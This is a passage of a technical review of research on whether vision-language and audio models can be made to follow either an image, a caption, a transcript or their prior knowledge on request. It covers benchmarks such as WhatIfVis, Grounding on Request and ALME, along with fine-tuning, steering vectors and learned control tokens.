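The main score uses the log-probabilities of the two candidate answers. Suppose that under "consider only the image" the model assigns −0.7 to "desert" and −1.6 to "cityscape". "Desert" is more likely, which is correct. Under "ignore the image" it assigns −1.0 to "desert" and −1.3 to "cityscape". The instruction has reduced the gap from 0.9 to 0.3, but "desert" is still more likely and is now the wrong answer, so the model fails the item.

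Paired accuracy is the share of items that the model gets right under both instructions. If *a<sub>i</sub>* is the answer from the image for item *i* and *b<sub>i</sub>* the answer from prior knowledge,

$$\text{PairAcc}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[p(a_i\mid \text{consider})>p(b_i\mid \text{consider})\big]\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[p(b_i\mid \text{ignore})>p(a_i\mid \text{ignore})\big]$$

where **1** equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A stricter version requires the model to write exactly the expected answer both times.

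WhatIfVis takes its prior answers from the source datasets, although models do not all have the same prior knowledge. In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images without showing them the images, and found that agreement between models was below 80 per cent. Some failures on WhatIfVis may therefore come from models that never favoured the supposed prior answer.

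Li and colleagues tested six models: Qwen2.5-VL at 3 and 7 billion parameters, Qwen3.5 at 4 and 9 billion, and Gemma-4 E2B and E4B. Before further training, the models' average paired accuracy was 14.7 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from picking one of the two answers at random each time.

The models scored below chance because their preference rarely changed with the instruction. On average, they preferred the right answer for 45.7 per cent of items when told to use the image and 68.9 per cent when told to ignore it. Together with the paired accuracy, these figures imply that the models preferred the prior answer both times for about 54 per cent of items, the image's answer both times for 31 per cent, and the right answer both times for almost all the rest.

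The models leaned towards the image for colour and size, and towards prior knowledge for count, weight and spatial-temporal questions. Paired accuracy was 32.8 per cent for colour, 20.8 per cent for spatial-temporal questions, 2.8 per cent for count and 0.5 per cent for weight.

### Where fine-tuning transferred

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned all six models with LoRA on 1,136 spatial-temporal examples, each with one of the two instructions and its matching answer. Average paired accuracy across all five attributes rose from 14.7 to 52.7 per cent, and from 8.2 to 35.9 per cent under the stricter measure.

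Scores on colour and spatial-temporal questions improved most, approaching 80 per cent. The training included no colour questions, so the models had learned something more general than how to answer questions about surroundings. Scores on count questions improved but stayed lower than those for every other attribute except weight, which hardly changed.

Li and colleagues suggest that count and weight are hard to improve through the training because they require a further inference. A weight item might show a pencil outweighing a basketball on a balance scale. The model has to work out from the tilt which object is heavier, and the answer contradicts what it knows about pencils. Training a model to follow the image cannot help if it draws the wrong conclusion from the image. This third kind of failure fits neither hypothesis well. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning,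 so the experiment does not show whether working through the scale step by step would help.

### Finding the layers and editing one direction

The researchers used activation patching to find where a model chooses between the image and its prior knowledge. This method copies activations from one run of a model into another. They ran a fine-tuned model on the Eiffel Tower item with the instruction "consider only the image" and saved the attention outputs at the last position, where the model is about to write its answer. Then they ran it with "ignore the image" and replaced the attention outputs in some layers with the saved ones. If the model then answered "desert", those layers carried information that determines which source the model uses. They also patched in the opposite direction.

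In all six models, the decisive layers formed a band in the middle to upper part of the network. The widest band, in Qwen3.5-4B, spanned 12 layers, from 10 to 21. The researchers patched only the fine-tuned models because the original ones passed too few items, so the band could partly reflect the fine-tuning.

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) reduce that concern in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* by patching five models of 3 to 10 billion parameters that they had not fine-tuned. They used recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour the object is in the picture or what colour it usually is. All the models answered the "usually" question correctly more than 90 per cent of the time on ordinary images, but accuracy fell to between 17.7 and 55.7 per cent on recoloured ones because the models tended to report the colour in the picture.

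The decisive layers in these models also began in the second half of the network, and between 2.5 and 4.8 per cent of attention heads accounted for most of the effect on the answer. (An attention head is a part of a layer that brings in information from other positions in the sequence.) When Lietzow and colleagues switched off the heads that promoted the prior answer, between 68 and 96 per cent of correct answers to the "usually" question changed to the colour in the picture. Answers to the question about the picture changed in only 0.8 to 7.5 per cent of cases. They conclude that the models follow the image by default and need extra processing to answer from prior knowledge instead. This fits the WhatIfVis results for colour, the only attribute Lietzow and colleagues tested, but not the results for count, where models usually answer from prior knowledge.

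Li and colleagues next looked for a single direction that controls the choice. They adapted a method that Minder and colleagues had developed for text. Let *h* be the activation at the last position after the chosen layer, and *u* a direction of length 1. The part of *h* that lies along *u* is (*u*<sup>⊤</sup>*h*)*u*. The intervention removes it and puts a fixed amount *c* in its place:

$$\tilde h = h-(u^\top h)\,u + c\,u$$

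In two dimensions, *u* might be (0.6, 0.8) and *h* might be (5, 0). The component of *h* along *u* is then 3. Setting *c* to −2 changes *h* to (2, −4), whose component along *u* is −2 and whose component at right angles to *u* is unchanged. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so the edit leaves nearly all of the activation unchanged.

To learn *u*, the researchers took the component along *u* from a run with one instruction, inserted it into a run with the other, and adjusted *u* until the second run gave the first run's answer. They then chose two values of *c* for each model, one to favour the image and one to favour prior knowledge. They used only spatial-temporal examples for both steps.

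They applied the vector to the original models without fine-tuning or instructions in the prompt. Average paired accuracy was 37.7 per cent, compared with 14.7 per cent for the written instructions. All six models improved, by 14.4 to 34.8 points. A random direction with the same settings gave 5.9 per cent, so the benefit depends on the specific direction and does not come from simply editing activations.

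The fall from 14.7 to 5.9, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that a random vector disrupts the model, compares two tests with different starting points. Without an instruction in the prompt, an edit that did nothing would leave the two runs identical, and the model would fail every item. The right comparison is therefore zero, and relative to that a random vector has a small effect.

Even with the learned vector, someone still has to decide for each question whether the image or prior knowledge should win.

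### The same facts in a sentence

Each WhatIfVis item also has a sentence that states the altered fact, such as "The Eiffel Tower is surrounded by the desert". Li and colleagues repeated the tests with this sentence in place of the image. Without further training, average paired accuracy was 43.4 per cent, almost three times the accuracy with images.

Models followed the evidence 73.9 per cent of the time when it was a sentence and 45.7 per cent when it was an image. When told to ignore the evidence, they gave the prior answer 69.5 per cent of the time for sentences and 68.9 per cent for images. Li and colleagues conclude that the difference arises almost entirely when models have to follow visual evidence, and that models ignore both forms about equally well.

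The conclusion about ignoring evidence is open to doubt because a model that always gives the prior answer passes every "ignore" test without responding to the instruction. This happened far more often with images than with sentences. The next table combines the published averages to show how the models' preferences divided between the two instructions, as a percentage of items. "Evidence" means the image or the sentence.

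| Evidence and means of control | Right both times | Prior answer both times | Evidence both times | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, instruction only | 14.7 | 54.2 | 31.0 | 0.1 |
| Image, steering vector | 37.7 | 39.9 | 17.0 | 5.4 |
| Image, fine-tuning | 52.7 | 35.7 | 9.8 | 1.8 |
| Sentence, instruction only | 43.4 | 26.1 | 30.5 | 0.0 |
| Sentence, steering vector | 53.3 | 21.4 | 20.4 | 4.9 |
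| Sentence, fine-tuning | 86.3 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 0.1 |

A fairer test of whether models can ignore the evidence counts only the items where they followed it when told to. When the evidence was a sentence, the models switched to the prior answer on about 59 per cent of those items when told to ignore it (43.4 divided by 73.9). When it was an image, they switched on only about 32 per cent (14.7 divided by 45.7), so by this measure images were harder to ignore as well as harder to follow.

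The table also shows that the steering vector pushed about 5 per cent of items the wrong way under both settings. The written instructions almost never did this.

The gap between images and sentences was wider in the larger model of each family. It grew from 9.1 to 20.6 points in Qwen2.5-VL, from 18.0 to 55.8 in Qwen3.5 and from 26.8 to 41.5 in Gemma-4. This trend is based on only two sizes per family, none above 9 billion parameters. The gap may also have widened because control over text improved faster, rather than because larger models control images less well.

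The comparison favours text because the prompt supplies the start of the reply, "The Eiffel Tower is surrounded by", and a model can complete it by copying the last words of the sentence it was given. With an image, it has to recognise a desert and find the word for it. Li and colleagues therefore call the text results an upper bound. The gap between text and image is clearest for count, where paired accuracy was 60.4 per cent with a sentence and 2.8 per cent with an image. It is smaller for colour, at 49.1 and 32.8 per cent. They attribute this pattern to differences in the model's visual access to the evidence rather than in its later decision. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their main claim that the problem lies in how models use evidence they already have.

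### What counts as seeing

Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026) reached a different result in *See, Think, Use* with altered images from the same source. They tested Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B on counting questions about animals and other subjects. To test perception, they asked each model to draw a box around every instance of what it had to count. If the number of boxes was wrong, they recorded a failure to see. If the boxes were right and the model could answer from a written description but still gave the wrong count, they recorded a failure to use what it had seen.

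With images limited to 256 visual tokens, failures to see made up 69.3 per cent of Qwen3-VL-8B's results and 88.6 per cent of InternVL3.5-8B's. Failures of use made up 26.5 and 3.6 per cent respectively. This appears to support the perception hypothesis for the kind of image on which Li and colleagues rejected it.

Much of the disagreement comes from how perception is defined. Li and colleagues test whether a separate network can recover the fifth leg from the model's activations, while Ding and colleagues test whether the model can point to it by drawing a box. A model could hold the information and still fail to draw the box. On V\*, a set of questions about small objects in large images, InternVL3.5-8B answered 52.9 per cent correctly but drew a correct box for only 0.5 per cent.

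Ding and colleagues also found strong evidence that models make poor use of what they detect in an image. They selected the pairs of original and altered images for which the model drew different numbers of boxes. Qwen3-VL-8B changed its answer for only 10.9 per cent of these pairs, InternVL3.5-8B for 24.6 per cent and the larger Qwen3-VL-32B for 19.6 per cent. When they put the model's own boxes into the prompt before the question, the figures rose to between 60.9 and 65.2 per cent.

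This remedy works only if the boxes are right. With more visual tokens, it raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the altered images from 8.1 to 29.8 per cent. The accuracy of InternVL3.5-8B, whose boxes were usually wrong, fell from 10.5 to 7.2 per cent.

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, looked for the same problem in ordinary photographs, using questions about an object's colour, material or shape. They ranked the words in the model's vocabulary by how well they matched each image vector. If a traffic light is red, the vectors that cover it should match "red" better than other colour words. One classifier combined these rankings across all layers, and a second checked whether the model's activations distinguished the object from its surroundings. The classifiers found the evidence for the correct answer in 84.4 per cent of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0 per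 cent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

Because classifiers can find evidence that is not there, Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower bound. They added noise to the object and measured how often the classifiers then found nothing. If *μ* is the true share of errors in which the evidence is present, then

$$\mu \ge 1-\frac{P(\text{nothing found in the original image})}{P(\text{nothing found in the noisy image})}$$

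where both probabilities refer to images on which the model made an error. For LLaVA-1.6-7B, the classifiers found nothing in 15.6 per cent of the original images. The published bound of 77.5 per cent implies that they found nothing in about 69 per cent of the noisy ones. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B the bound is 61.0 per cent. The formula assumes that the classifiers would report nothing at least as often for images whose evidence the model had truly failed to encode as they do for the noisy images.

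The researchers then increased the model's attention to the object. This corrected 25.2 per cent of errors where the classifiers had found evidence and 12 per cent of the others. The difference supports their diagnosis, although most errors remained. They gave the classifiers and the attention method the object's location, but the model had to find it. Some errors they attribute to the model not using the evidence may therefore be failures to locate the object in a crowded scene.

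### Details that the encoder loses

These findings don't show that the use hypothesis holds for small or subtle details, which Li and colleagues deliberately left out. Many models use CLIP, an encoder trained to match whole images with their captions. According to *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), this training favours overall meaning, and CLIP often misses fine detail. The researchers tried to compensate by combining features from three depths of the encoder.

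*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) tested models on pairs of images that CLIP encodes almost identically but that another encoder, DINOv2, separates clearly. The researchers wrote questions about the visible differences in each pair and gave a model credit only if it answered correctly for both images. All the models they tested, including GPT-4V, struggled. When two images produce nearly the same vectors, the language model has little information to distinguish them.

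Ding and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models. Giving Qwen3-VL-8B more visual tokens raised its accuracy on the small objects in V\* from 59.2 to 82.7 per cent, while asking it to reason made almost no difference. On the altered counting images, more visual tokens raised accuracy only from 4.2 to 8.1 per cent. A developer can therefore expect higher resolution to help much more with small details, such as a price tag, than with details that contradict what the model knows, such as a fifth leg.

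### Larger and newer models

None of these other studies repeats the reconstruction test, so the direct evidence that the altered detail survives still comes from three models of about 4 billion parameters or fewer. But researchers have tested whether newer and larger models answer correctly when an image contradicts prior knowledge.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models' counting on 554 pairs of images, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Average accuracy fell from 91.6 per cent on the normal images to 49.5 on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9 and 97.5. About three quarters of the models' errors on altered images gave the normal count, whereas poor counting alone would have spread the errors over other numbers. The best scores on altered images included 64.6 per cent for Gemma-4-31B and 62.1 for Qwen3.8-27B. Anthropic's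 Sonnet 5 scored 47.5 per cent, although it had the highest accuracy on the normal images.

Models wrongly gave the normal count for 64 to 67 per cent of images with a part removed, compared with 22 to 36 per cent of those with a part added. The reconstruction test results don't list missing legs separately.

The image itself seems to prompt models to answer from prior knowledge. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question hardly changed the results, but blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised average accuracy by 4.3 points. Ding and colleagues similarly found that Qwen3-VL-8B gave the familiar count for 75.9 per cent of altered images, but for only 16.6 per cent of the same questions without an image.

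Ma and colleagues tested 24 models on 4,500 images of rare but possible scenes, which are less artificial than images of rabbits with four ears. They recorded each model's answers without the images, then removed the questions it got right. After seeing the image, GPT-5.5 kept its wrong answer on 26.0 per cent of the remaining questions, compared with 28.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and 30.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average rate mostly falls as models grow. In the InternVL3.5 family, it dropped from 51.5 per cent at 2 billion parameters to 30.0 per cent at 38 billion. Ma and colleagues say that the problem does not improve with scale, but that claim fits some categories of question better than the overall results.

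These two benchmarks contain only questions about what the image shows. They do not test whether the newer models can ignore an image on request, so they cover half of what paired accuracy measures.

Prompts that tell the model to rely on the image have helped only slightly. Alzahrani and colleagues warned models that some images were altered and told them to count only what they saw, which raised accuracy on altered images by 4.3 points. Reasoning has had mixed results. In the same test, turning on the built-in reasoning modes of four Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 models added 3.8 points. But when Ma and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B to think step by step, the share of cases in which it kept its original answer rose from 42.7 to 47.7 per cent.

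Fine-tuning helped more. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on written descriptions of rare but real situations, chosen to contradict the model's most confident beliefs. The rate at which the model kept its original answer fell from 42.7 to 35.1 per cent, even though the training material was text.

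## When an image and its caption disagree

A user can read and change a caption, unlike a model's prior knowledge. If an image shows a purple frog and the caption describes it as green, she might want the answer from the image because she distrusts the caption, or the answer from the caption so that she can correct it. *Grounding on Request* (Dassen, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a user can choose which source a model follows. Its test keeps the instruction fixed and changes the evidence, whereas the WhatIfVis test did the reverse.

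### A correct answer can fail both tests

The model correctly answers "purple" when told to go by the image, but this doesn't show that its answer depends on the image. Dassen and colleagues therefore edit one source at a time. If they turn the frog in the image orange, the answer should become "orange". If they restore the image and change the caption to "blue", the answer should still be "purple".

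Let *C* be the original question with its image and caption, *s* the source the user asks for and *v* the answer that source supports. *C*′<sub>s</sub> is the version with the requested source edited to support *v*′, and *C*′<sub>u</sub> the version with the other source edited. If *ŷ* is the model's answer, the three scores are

$$\text{Accuracy}=\Pr[\hat y(C)=v]$$

$$\text{FLIP}=\Pr[\hat y(C)=v \text{ and } \hat y(C'_s)=v'],\qquad \text{STAY}=\Pr[\hat y(C)=v \text{ and } \hat y(C'_u)=v]$$

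FLIP and STAY both require the first answer to be right, so neither score can be higher than accuracy on the same items. The software gives the model three or four candidate answers and takes the one with the highest log-probability. The invented log-probabilities below show how a model can answer the original question correctly and still fail both tests.

| Image | Caption | Purple | Green | Orange | Blue | Answer |
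|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | "green" | −1.0 | −1.2 | −3.5 | −3.5 | Purple |
| Orange | "green" | −3.5 | −1.2 | −1.4 | −3.5 | Green |
| Purple | "blue" | −1.0 | −3.5 | −3.5 | −0.9 | Blue |

This model gives the two sources almost equal weight, and "purple" happened to score slightly higher than "green". The edits always leave the image and caption in conflict. If the new image had shown a green frog, a model that followed the caption would also have passed.

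As on WhatIfVis, a model must score well on both kinds of request to be called controllable, because a model that always follows the image would pass every image request.

Dassen and colleagues used four benchmarks. Visual-Counterfactual changes the colour of an object, ColorSwap exchanges the colours of two objects, and COCO-CF replaces one thing in a natural scene with another. They built the fourth, Ground-CF, from simple rendered scenes that vary in colour, shape, count and position.

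### Which source models follow by default

The next table shows what percentage of the time each model chose the image's answer and the caption's answer when the prompt did not say which to use. Where the two figures add up to less than 100, the model sometimes chose an answer that neither source supported.

| Benchmark | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual-Counterfactual | 16.7 / 83.3 | 26.7 / 73.3 | 41.7 / 58.3 |
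| ColorSwap | 40.7 / 57.1 | 52.9 / 42.9 | 55.7 / 40.0 |
| COCO-CF | 21.4 / 57.9 | 27.1 / 67.1 | 16.4 / 78.6 |
| Ground-CF | 45.7 / 47.7 | 71.1 / 21.7 | 62.0 / 27.1 |

These figures come from the paper's full results. Its separate summary of default preferences gives different figures. On Visual-Counterfactual, the summary shows Qwen3.5-4B evenly split and Qwen3.5-2B favouring the image by 67 to 33. In both sets of figures, Gemma-3-4B favours the caption throughout, while the two Qwen models favour the caption on COCO-CF and the image on ColorSwap and Ground-CF. Increasing the image's influence for every model and task would therefore make some of these imbalances worse.

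In *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured which source 20 open models and GPT-4o-mini favour by default. Their benchmark, MC², pairs 2,000 photographs with short passages that contradict them. They kept only items that models could understand from either the photograph or the passage alone, and every model scored above 95 per cent when given just one. This makes MC² a purer test of preference than the four benchmarks above, where a model may choose the caption because it cannot make out the image. Zhang and colleagues asked each two-option question twice, swapping the options the second time, and discarded answers that changed.

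Most of the models followed the text more often than the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B followed the image in only 13.4 per cent of its consistent answers, compared with 78.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 81.5 per cent for InternVL3-78B. Within each family, larger models followed the image more often. The kind of question also mattered. GPT-4o-mini gave the image's answer to 94.4 per cent of questions about sport but only 19.4 per cent of counting questions.

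A sensible default would depend on how clear each source is. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) points out that benchmarks with clean images and text cannot measure whether models take clarity into account, so it blurs the image and corrupts the text separately. Zhang and colleagues ran a simpler test in which they degraded one source and counted only the other's answer as correct. LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 25.4 per cent and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 49.1 per cent, so neither reliably switched to the better source unprompted.

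### What a written instruction changes

Dassen and colleagues next told the models which source to use, for example by asking, "According to the image (and only the image), what is the answer?" Average accuracy rose from 39.8 to 55.5 per cent when the models were asked about the image, and from 54.6 to 84.8 per cent when they were asked about the caption. These averages imply that the models answered at least 40 per cent of items correctly under both instructions. That is well above the 14.7 per cent on WhatIfVis, where the competing source was prior knowledge, although the models and tasks differ.

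Many initially correct answers to image requests failed after an edit. In 9 of the 12 settings (three models on four benchmarks), at least a quarter of the initially correct answers to image requests failed FLIP. The share was below a quarter in every setting for caption requests, though Qwen3.5-2B on ColorSwap came close, at 24.6 per cent. At least a tenth of the initially correct answers failed STAY in 11 settings for image requests, compared with 2 for caption requests.

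On image requests in COCO-CF, Gemma-3-4B answered 47 of 140 items correctly (33.6 per cent accuracy), and 21 of those answers followed the edited image (15.0 per cent FLIP). Guessing among four candidates would get about 35 right, so many of the 47 may have been luck.

A failed FLIP may mean that the model followed the caption, or that it tried to use the new image and misread it. An edited caption, by contrast, contains the new answer as a word. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025) helps separate these causes because it also includes tests with only one source. Four models with 7 billion parameters were asked to report the content of a named source. Their accuracy was almost always lower when the other source contradicted the named one, so the conflict itself causes some of the errors.

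Instructions also had uneven effects on MC², where recognition is less of a problem. Telling InternVL3-14B to use the image raised the share of its answers that matched the image from 45.8 to 88.2 per cent. The share rose from 15.3 to 32.3 per cent for Qwen2-VL-7B and barely changed for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 52.2 to 51.4 per cent.

### A new word for each source

Dassen and colleagues propose adding two words to the model's vocabulary, "look" for the image and "read" for the caption, as entries separate from the ordinary English words. The method adapts neologism learning, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced for text in 2025. Training adjusts only the new words' embeddings, the vectors that represent them at the model's input. In Gemma-3-4B, each embedding has 2,560 numbers. A user can then put either word into a sentence, as in "Answer in a *look* manner". The software prevents the model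 from generating the new words.

Ordinary fine-tuning would teach the word from separate examples, raising the probability of "purple" for one frog and "orange" for another. It doesn't directly teach the model how its answer should change when the image does. The researchers therefore add a loss that compares the two versions of the same item. Let *m*(*y* | *C*) be the log-probability of answer *y* under the request. The first margin measures how much the old answer loses after the edit, and the second how much the new one gains:

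$$\Delta_{\text{old}}=m(v\mid C)-m(v\mid C'_s),\qquad \Delta_{\text{new}}=m(v'\mid C'_s)-m(v'\mid C)$$

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(\gamma\Delta_{\text{old}})-\log\sigma(\gamma\Delta_{\text{new}})$$

Here *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>). The loss falls as either margin grows, and *γ*, which they set to 0.1, controls how sharply it responds. Training minimises the sum of this loss and the ordinary one.

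Positive margins do not guarantee a successful FLIP. For example, the edit to the frog might lower the log-probability of "purple" from −0.5 to −1.0 and raise that of "orange" from −3.0 to −2.0. The margins are 0.5 and 1.0, and the gap between the two words shrinks by their sum, 1.5. But "purple" is still more likely, so the model gives the wrong answer. A third candidate could also be more likely than both. And because the loss never compares versions with different captions, it does not directly train the model to ignore the caption.

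The paired loss helped some models more than others. On Ground-CF, it raised Qwen3.5-4B's FLIP for image requests from 66.6 to 78.9 per cent compared with ordinary training. Some of that gain could come from the edited examples rather than the loss. Dassen and colleagues also trained the other two models on the same edited examples without the paired loss. On values absent from training, adding the loss raised FLIP from 53.9 to 60.4 per cent in Gemma-3-4B and from 58.8 to 61.9 per cent in Qwen3.5-2B. But on familiar values it lowered Qwen3.5-2B's score from 77.7 to 75.4 per cent, which contradicts the paper's general claim that the loss improves scores on both kinds of value.

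They also tried training STAY directly. This slightly improved some image scores but cut Qwen3.5-4B's FLIP for caption requests from 100 to 51.2 per cent, so they left it out.

### Learned words compared with prompt tuning and LoRA

Prompt tuning also trains a single vector per request, but places it at the start of the input instead of inside a sentence. The main LoRA comparison uses a separate set of added matrices for each source and trains 5,300 to 11,600 times as many parameters. The table shows average FLIP, in per cent, across the three models and four benchmarks. "New" values include colours, objects and counts that the researchers kept out of training.

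| Means of control | Image, familiar | Image, new | Caption, familiar | Caption, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 36.7 | 40.1 | 78.4 | 76.2 |
| Prompt tuning | 63.0 | 63.0 | 96.8 | 97.1 |
| Learned word | 66.4 | 65.7 | 91.7 | 90.2 |
| LoRA | 80.0 | 70.6 | 99.9 | 99.7 |

The learned word's lead over prompt tuning for images comes from one setting, Gemma-3-4B on COCO-CF, where prompt tuning failed almost completely, with a FLIP score of 1.4 per cent, and the learned word did not. Without that setting, the learned word scores 69.0 per cent on familiar values and 68.0 per cent on new ones, while prompt tuning scores 68.6 per cent on both. The learned word is therefore otherwise no better for images, and it is somewhat worse for captions.

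The learned word's average stayed stable on new values partly because the new items were slightly easier overall. The written instruction, which involves no training, scored higher on them. On Ground-CF, where the instruction scored about 48 per cent on both sets, the learned word fell from 72.5 to 60.8 per cent, halving its advantage over the instruction.

LoRA has the best averages, but Gemma-3-4B with LoRA reached only 40.0 per cent FLIP for image requests on ColorSwap, despite 92.1 per cent accuracy. LoRA also uses separate matrices, so the developer must load a different set for each request. Dassen and colleagues trained a joint version that responds to a written instruction, which is closer to what a user of the learned words would do, and tested it on Ground-CF. Its average FLIP for images was 82.1 per cent on familiar values and 63.7 per cent on new ones. On new values, it was only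 about 3 points above the learned word.

The models could not reliably explain the words that controlled their behavior. When asked whether "look" referred to the image or the caption, Gemma-3-4B chose the caption in the published example and answered correctly half the time overall.

News video was much harder. Dassen and colleagues used MultiVENT-G, in which people marked the part of each frame that identifies, say, a person or place in the news event. They trained new controls on it, with five vectors per request for the learned words and prompt tuning. To edit the image, they replaced the frame with another from the same video that supported a different answer. The table shows FLIP, in per cent, for image requests, first with the full frame and then with a crop around the marked evidence.

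| Means of control | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 19.1 / 26.6 | 16.2 / 36.4 | 11.0 / 17.3 |
| Prompt tuning | 17.3 / 24.9 | 15.6 / 34.7 | 13.3 / 21.4 |
| Learned word | 10.4 / 22.0 | 20.2 / 48.6 | 14.5 / 29.5 |
| LoRA | 19.1 / 41.6 | 37.6 / 59.5 | 35.3 / 53.8 |

With two candidates, independent guesses would be right on both frames of a pair 25 per cent of the time. Most full-frame scores are lower because the models tended to give the same answer to both frames. Gemma-3-4B with the learned word was right on 53.7 per cent of frames but on both frames of a pair only 10.4 per cent of the time, so it must have given the same answer to both in about 87 per cent of pairs. A model that ignored the frames and always gave the same answer to both would get exactly 50 per cent of frames right, yet Dassen and colleagues take the frame accuracy of 50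 to 66 per cent as a sign that the models can often answer single frames correctly.

Cropping raised every score without further training, so part of the difficulty is finding the evidence. A user would not normally have such a crop. By contrast, FLIP for caption requests was 85.0 to 90.3 per cent with the learned word and above 98 per cent with LoRA.

### Steering the preference and setting its strength

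Zhang and colleagues used a steering vector to change a model's preference between text and image. To compute it, they took the model's activations at the last input token under an instruction to use the text, subtracted those under an instruction to use the image, and averaged the differences. The resulting vector points towards the text. They scaled it to about the length of a typical activation and subtracted it from the model's activations to favour the image.

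In Qwen2-VL-7B, adding a steering vector derived from instructions raised the share of answers that matched the image to 48.1 per cent, compared with 15.3 by default and 32.3 with a written instruction. The method failed on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the model's weak response to instructions. This left no useful difference between the two sets of activations used to derive the vector.

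The right steering strength also varies between models. LLaVA-OneVision-7B matched the image in 57.1 per cent of answers at the standard strength, 32.6 per cent at one and a half times that strength and 3.9 per cent at double. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, steered towards the text, improved from 63.6 to 76.0 per cent at one and a half times the standard strength and dropped to 45.8 per cent at double.

In *AMPS*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that inputs to the same model also differ in this way. They gradually increased the steering strength for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 100 items. Weak steering left the model's preference unchanged on some items, while strong steering made it produce repetitive, meaningless or empty text on others.

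AMPS therefore sets the strength separately for each input. During training, the software adds noise to the stored representations of the image tokens, and then to those of the text tokens, and measures how sensitive the model's output is to each. From this it calculates *r*, the image's share of the total sensitivity, and compares it with the average share *r̄* for that kind of task:

$$\gamma = 1+\beta\,\frac{r-\bar r}{\bar r},\qquad v=(1+\gamma)\,(h_{\text{image}}-h_{\text{text}})$$

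The two *h* terms are the activations under the image and text instructions, and *β* determines how much the strength varies. If *β* is 0.5, *r̄* is 0.4 and *r* is 0.6, then *γ* is 1.25 and the multiplier is 2.25, compared with 2 for an average input. A small network learns to predict *v* from the activation produced without either instruction. Only this network runs at inference, and it adds about 3 per cent to the response time.

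Huang and colleagues compared AMPS with learn-to-steer, an earlier method that also predicts a vector for each input but does not scale it. The table shows the percentage of MC² answers that matched the requested source.

| Model | Image: none / learn-to-steer / AMPS | Text: none / learn-to-steer / AMPS |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.2 / 16.1 / 22.4 | 82.9 / 84.1 / 85.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 12.7 / 19.5 / 49.7 | 85.2 / 89.1 / 89.5 |
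| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 33.6 / 39.1 / 46.6 | 66.5 / 72.5 / 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.0 / 54.0 / 73.0 | 57.6 / 78.7 / 80.2 |

With AMPS, Qwen2.5-VL-7B must have followed both requests on at least 53 per cent of items. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the lower bound is only 8 per cent, because the model still chose the text most of the time when steered towards the image.

Some of these gains may come from stronger steering rather than from adapting the strength, because the AMPS formula roughly doubles the vector for an average input. But Huang and colleagues compared AMPS with learn-to-steer over a range of strengths and report that AMPS shifted preferences more and reduced the collapse at high strengths. This suggests that adaptation accounts for at least part of the benefit.

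### From choosing an answer to writing one

In the controlled tests, Dassen and colleagues compare the log-probabilities of a few candidate answers instead of letting the model write its own, so it cannot ramble, refuse or name a colour that isn't on the list. This measures preference precisely, but a model can prefer "purple" to the other candidates and still write something else. On WhatIfVis, for example, even the fine-tuned models scored much lower when they had to write the exact answer.

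Zhang and colleagues ran a small test of steering in free text. They steered Qwen2.5-VL-7B towards the text while it translated sentences accompanied by images, and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Steering improved modestly on a written instruction, raising the score from 9.45 to 10.2 for English to Turkish and from 18.98 to 19.89 for Turkish to English, and the model still produced usable translations. The images in this task often support the text, so the test provides little evidence of how a steered model would write when the two conflict.

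Free answers also let a model point out the contradiction, a response that the two-source tests leave out. In *CLASH*, Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko (2025) gave models 1,289 photographs with contradictory captions and included "Conflicting information" among four options. GPT-5 chose it 86.8 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 88.5 per cent, compared with 13.6 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini and 0.1 per cent for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Phi-3-Vision gave a reply that matched none of the option letters in 59.6 per cent of cases, a failure that comparing candidate probabilities cannot detect. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro may have scored high partly because the list of options showed them that a conflict was possible.

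## When speech and a written transcript disagree

A caller tells a voice assistant that he has three daughters, but the customer record in the model's prompt lists two. If the assistant goes by the record, it ignores his correction. Conflicts between speech and text allow a cleaner comparison than conflicts between an image and a caption, because speech and a transcript can contain exactly the same words. An experimenter can replace one with the other and see how much the form of the evidence matters.

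*When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (Billa, 2026) introduced a test of this kind, ALME, with 57,602 items in eight languages. Each item combines a short recording from Common Voice, a public collection of speech, with a transcript that has one altered element: a number, an adjective, an expression of time or a negation.

In one English item, the speaker says "his three daughters" and the transcript reads "his two daughters". The model receives both, with a warning that the transcript may be incorrect and an instruction to answer from what it hears. It then has to say how many daughters there are, choosing between "three" and "two". The text dominance ratio (TDR) is the share of valid answers that match the transcript:

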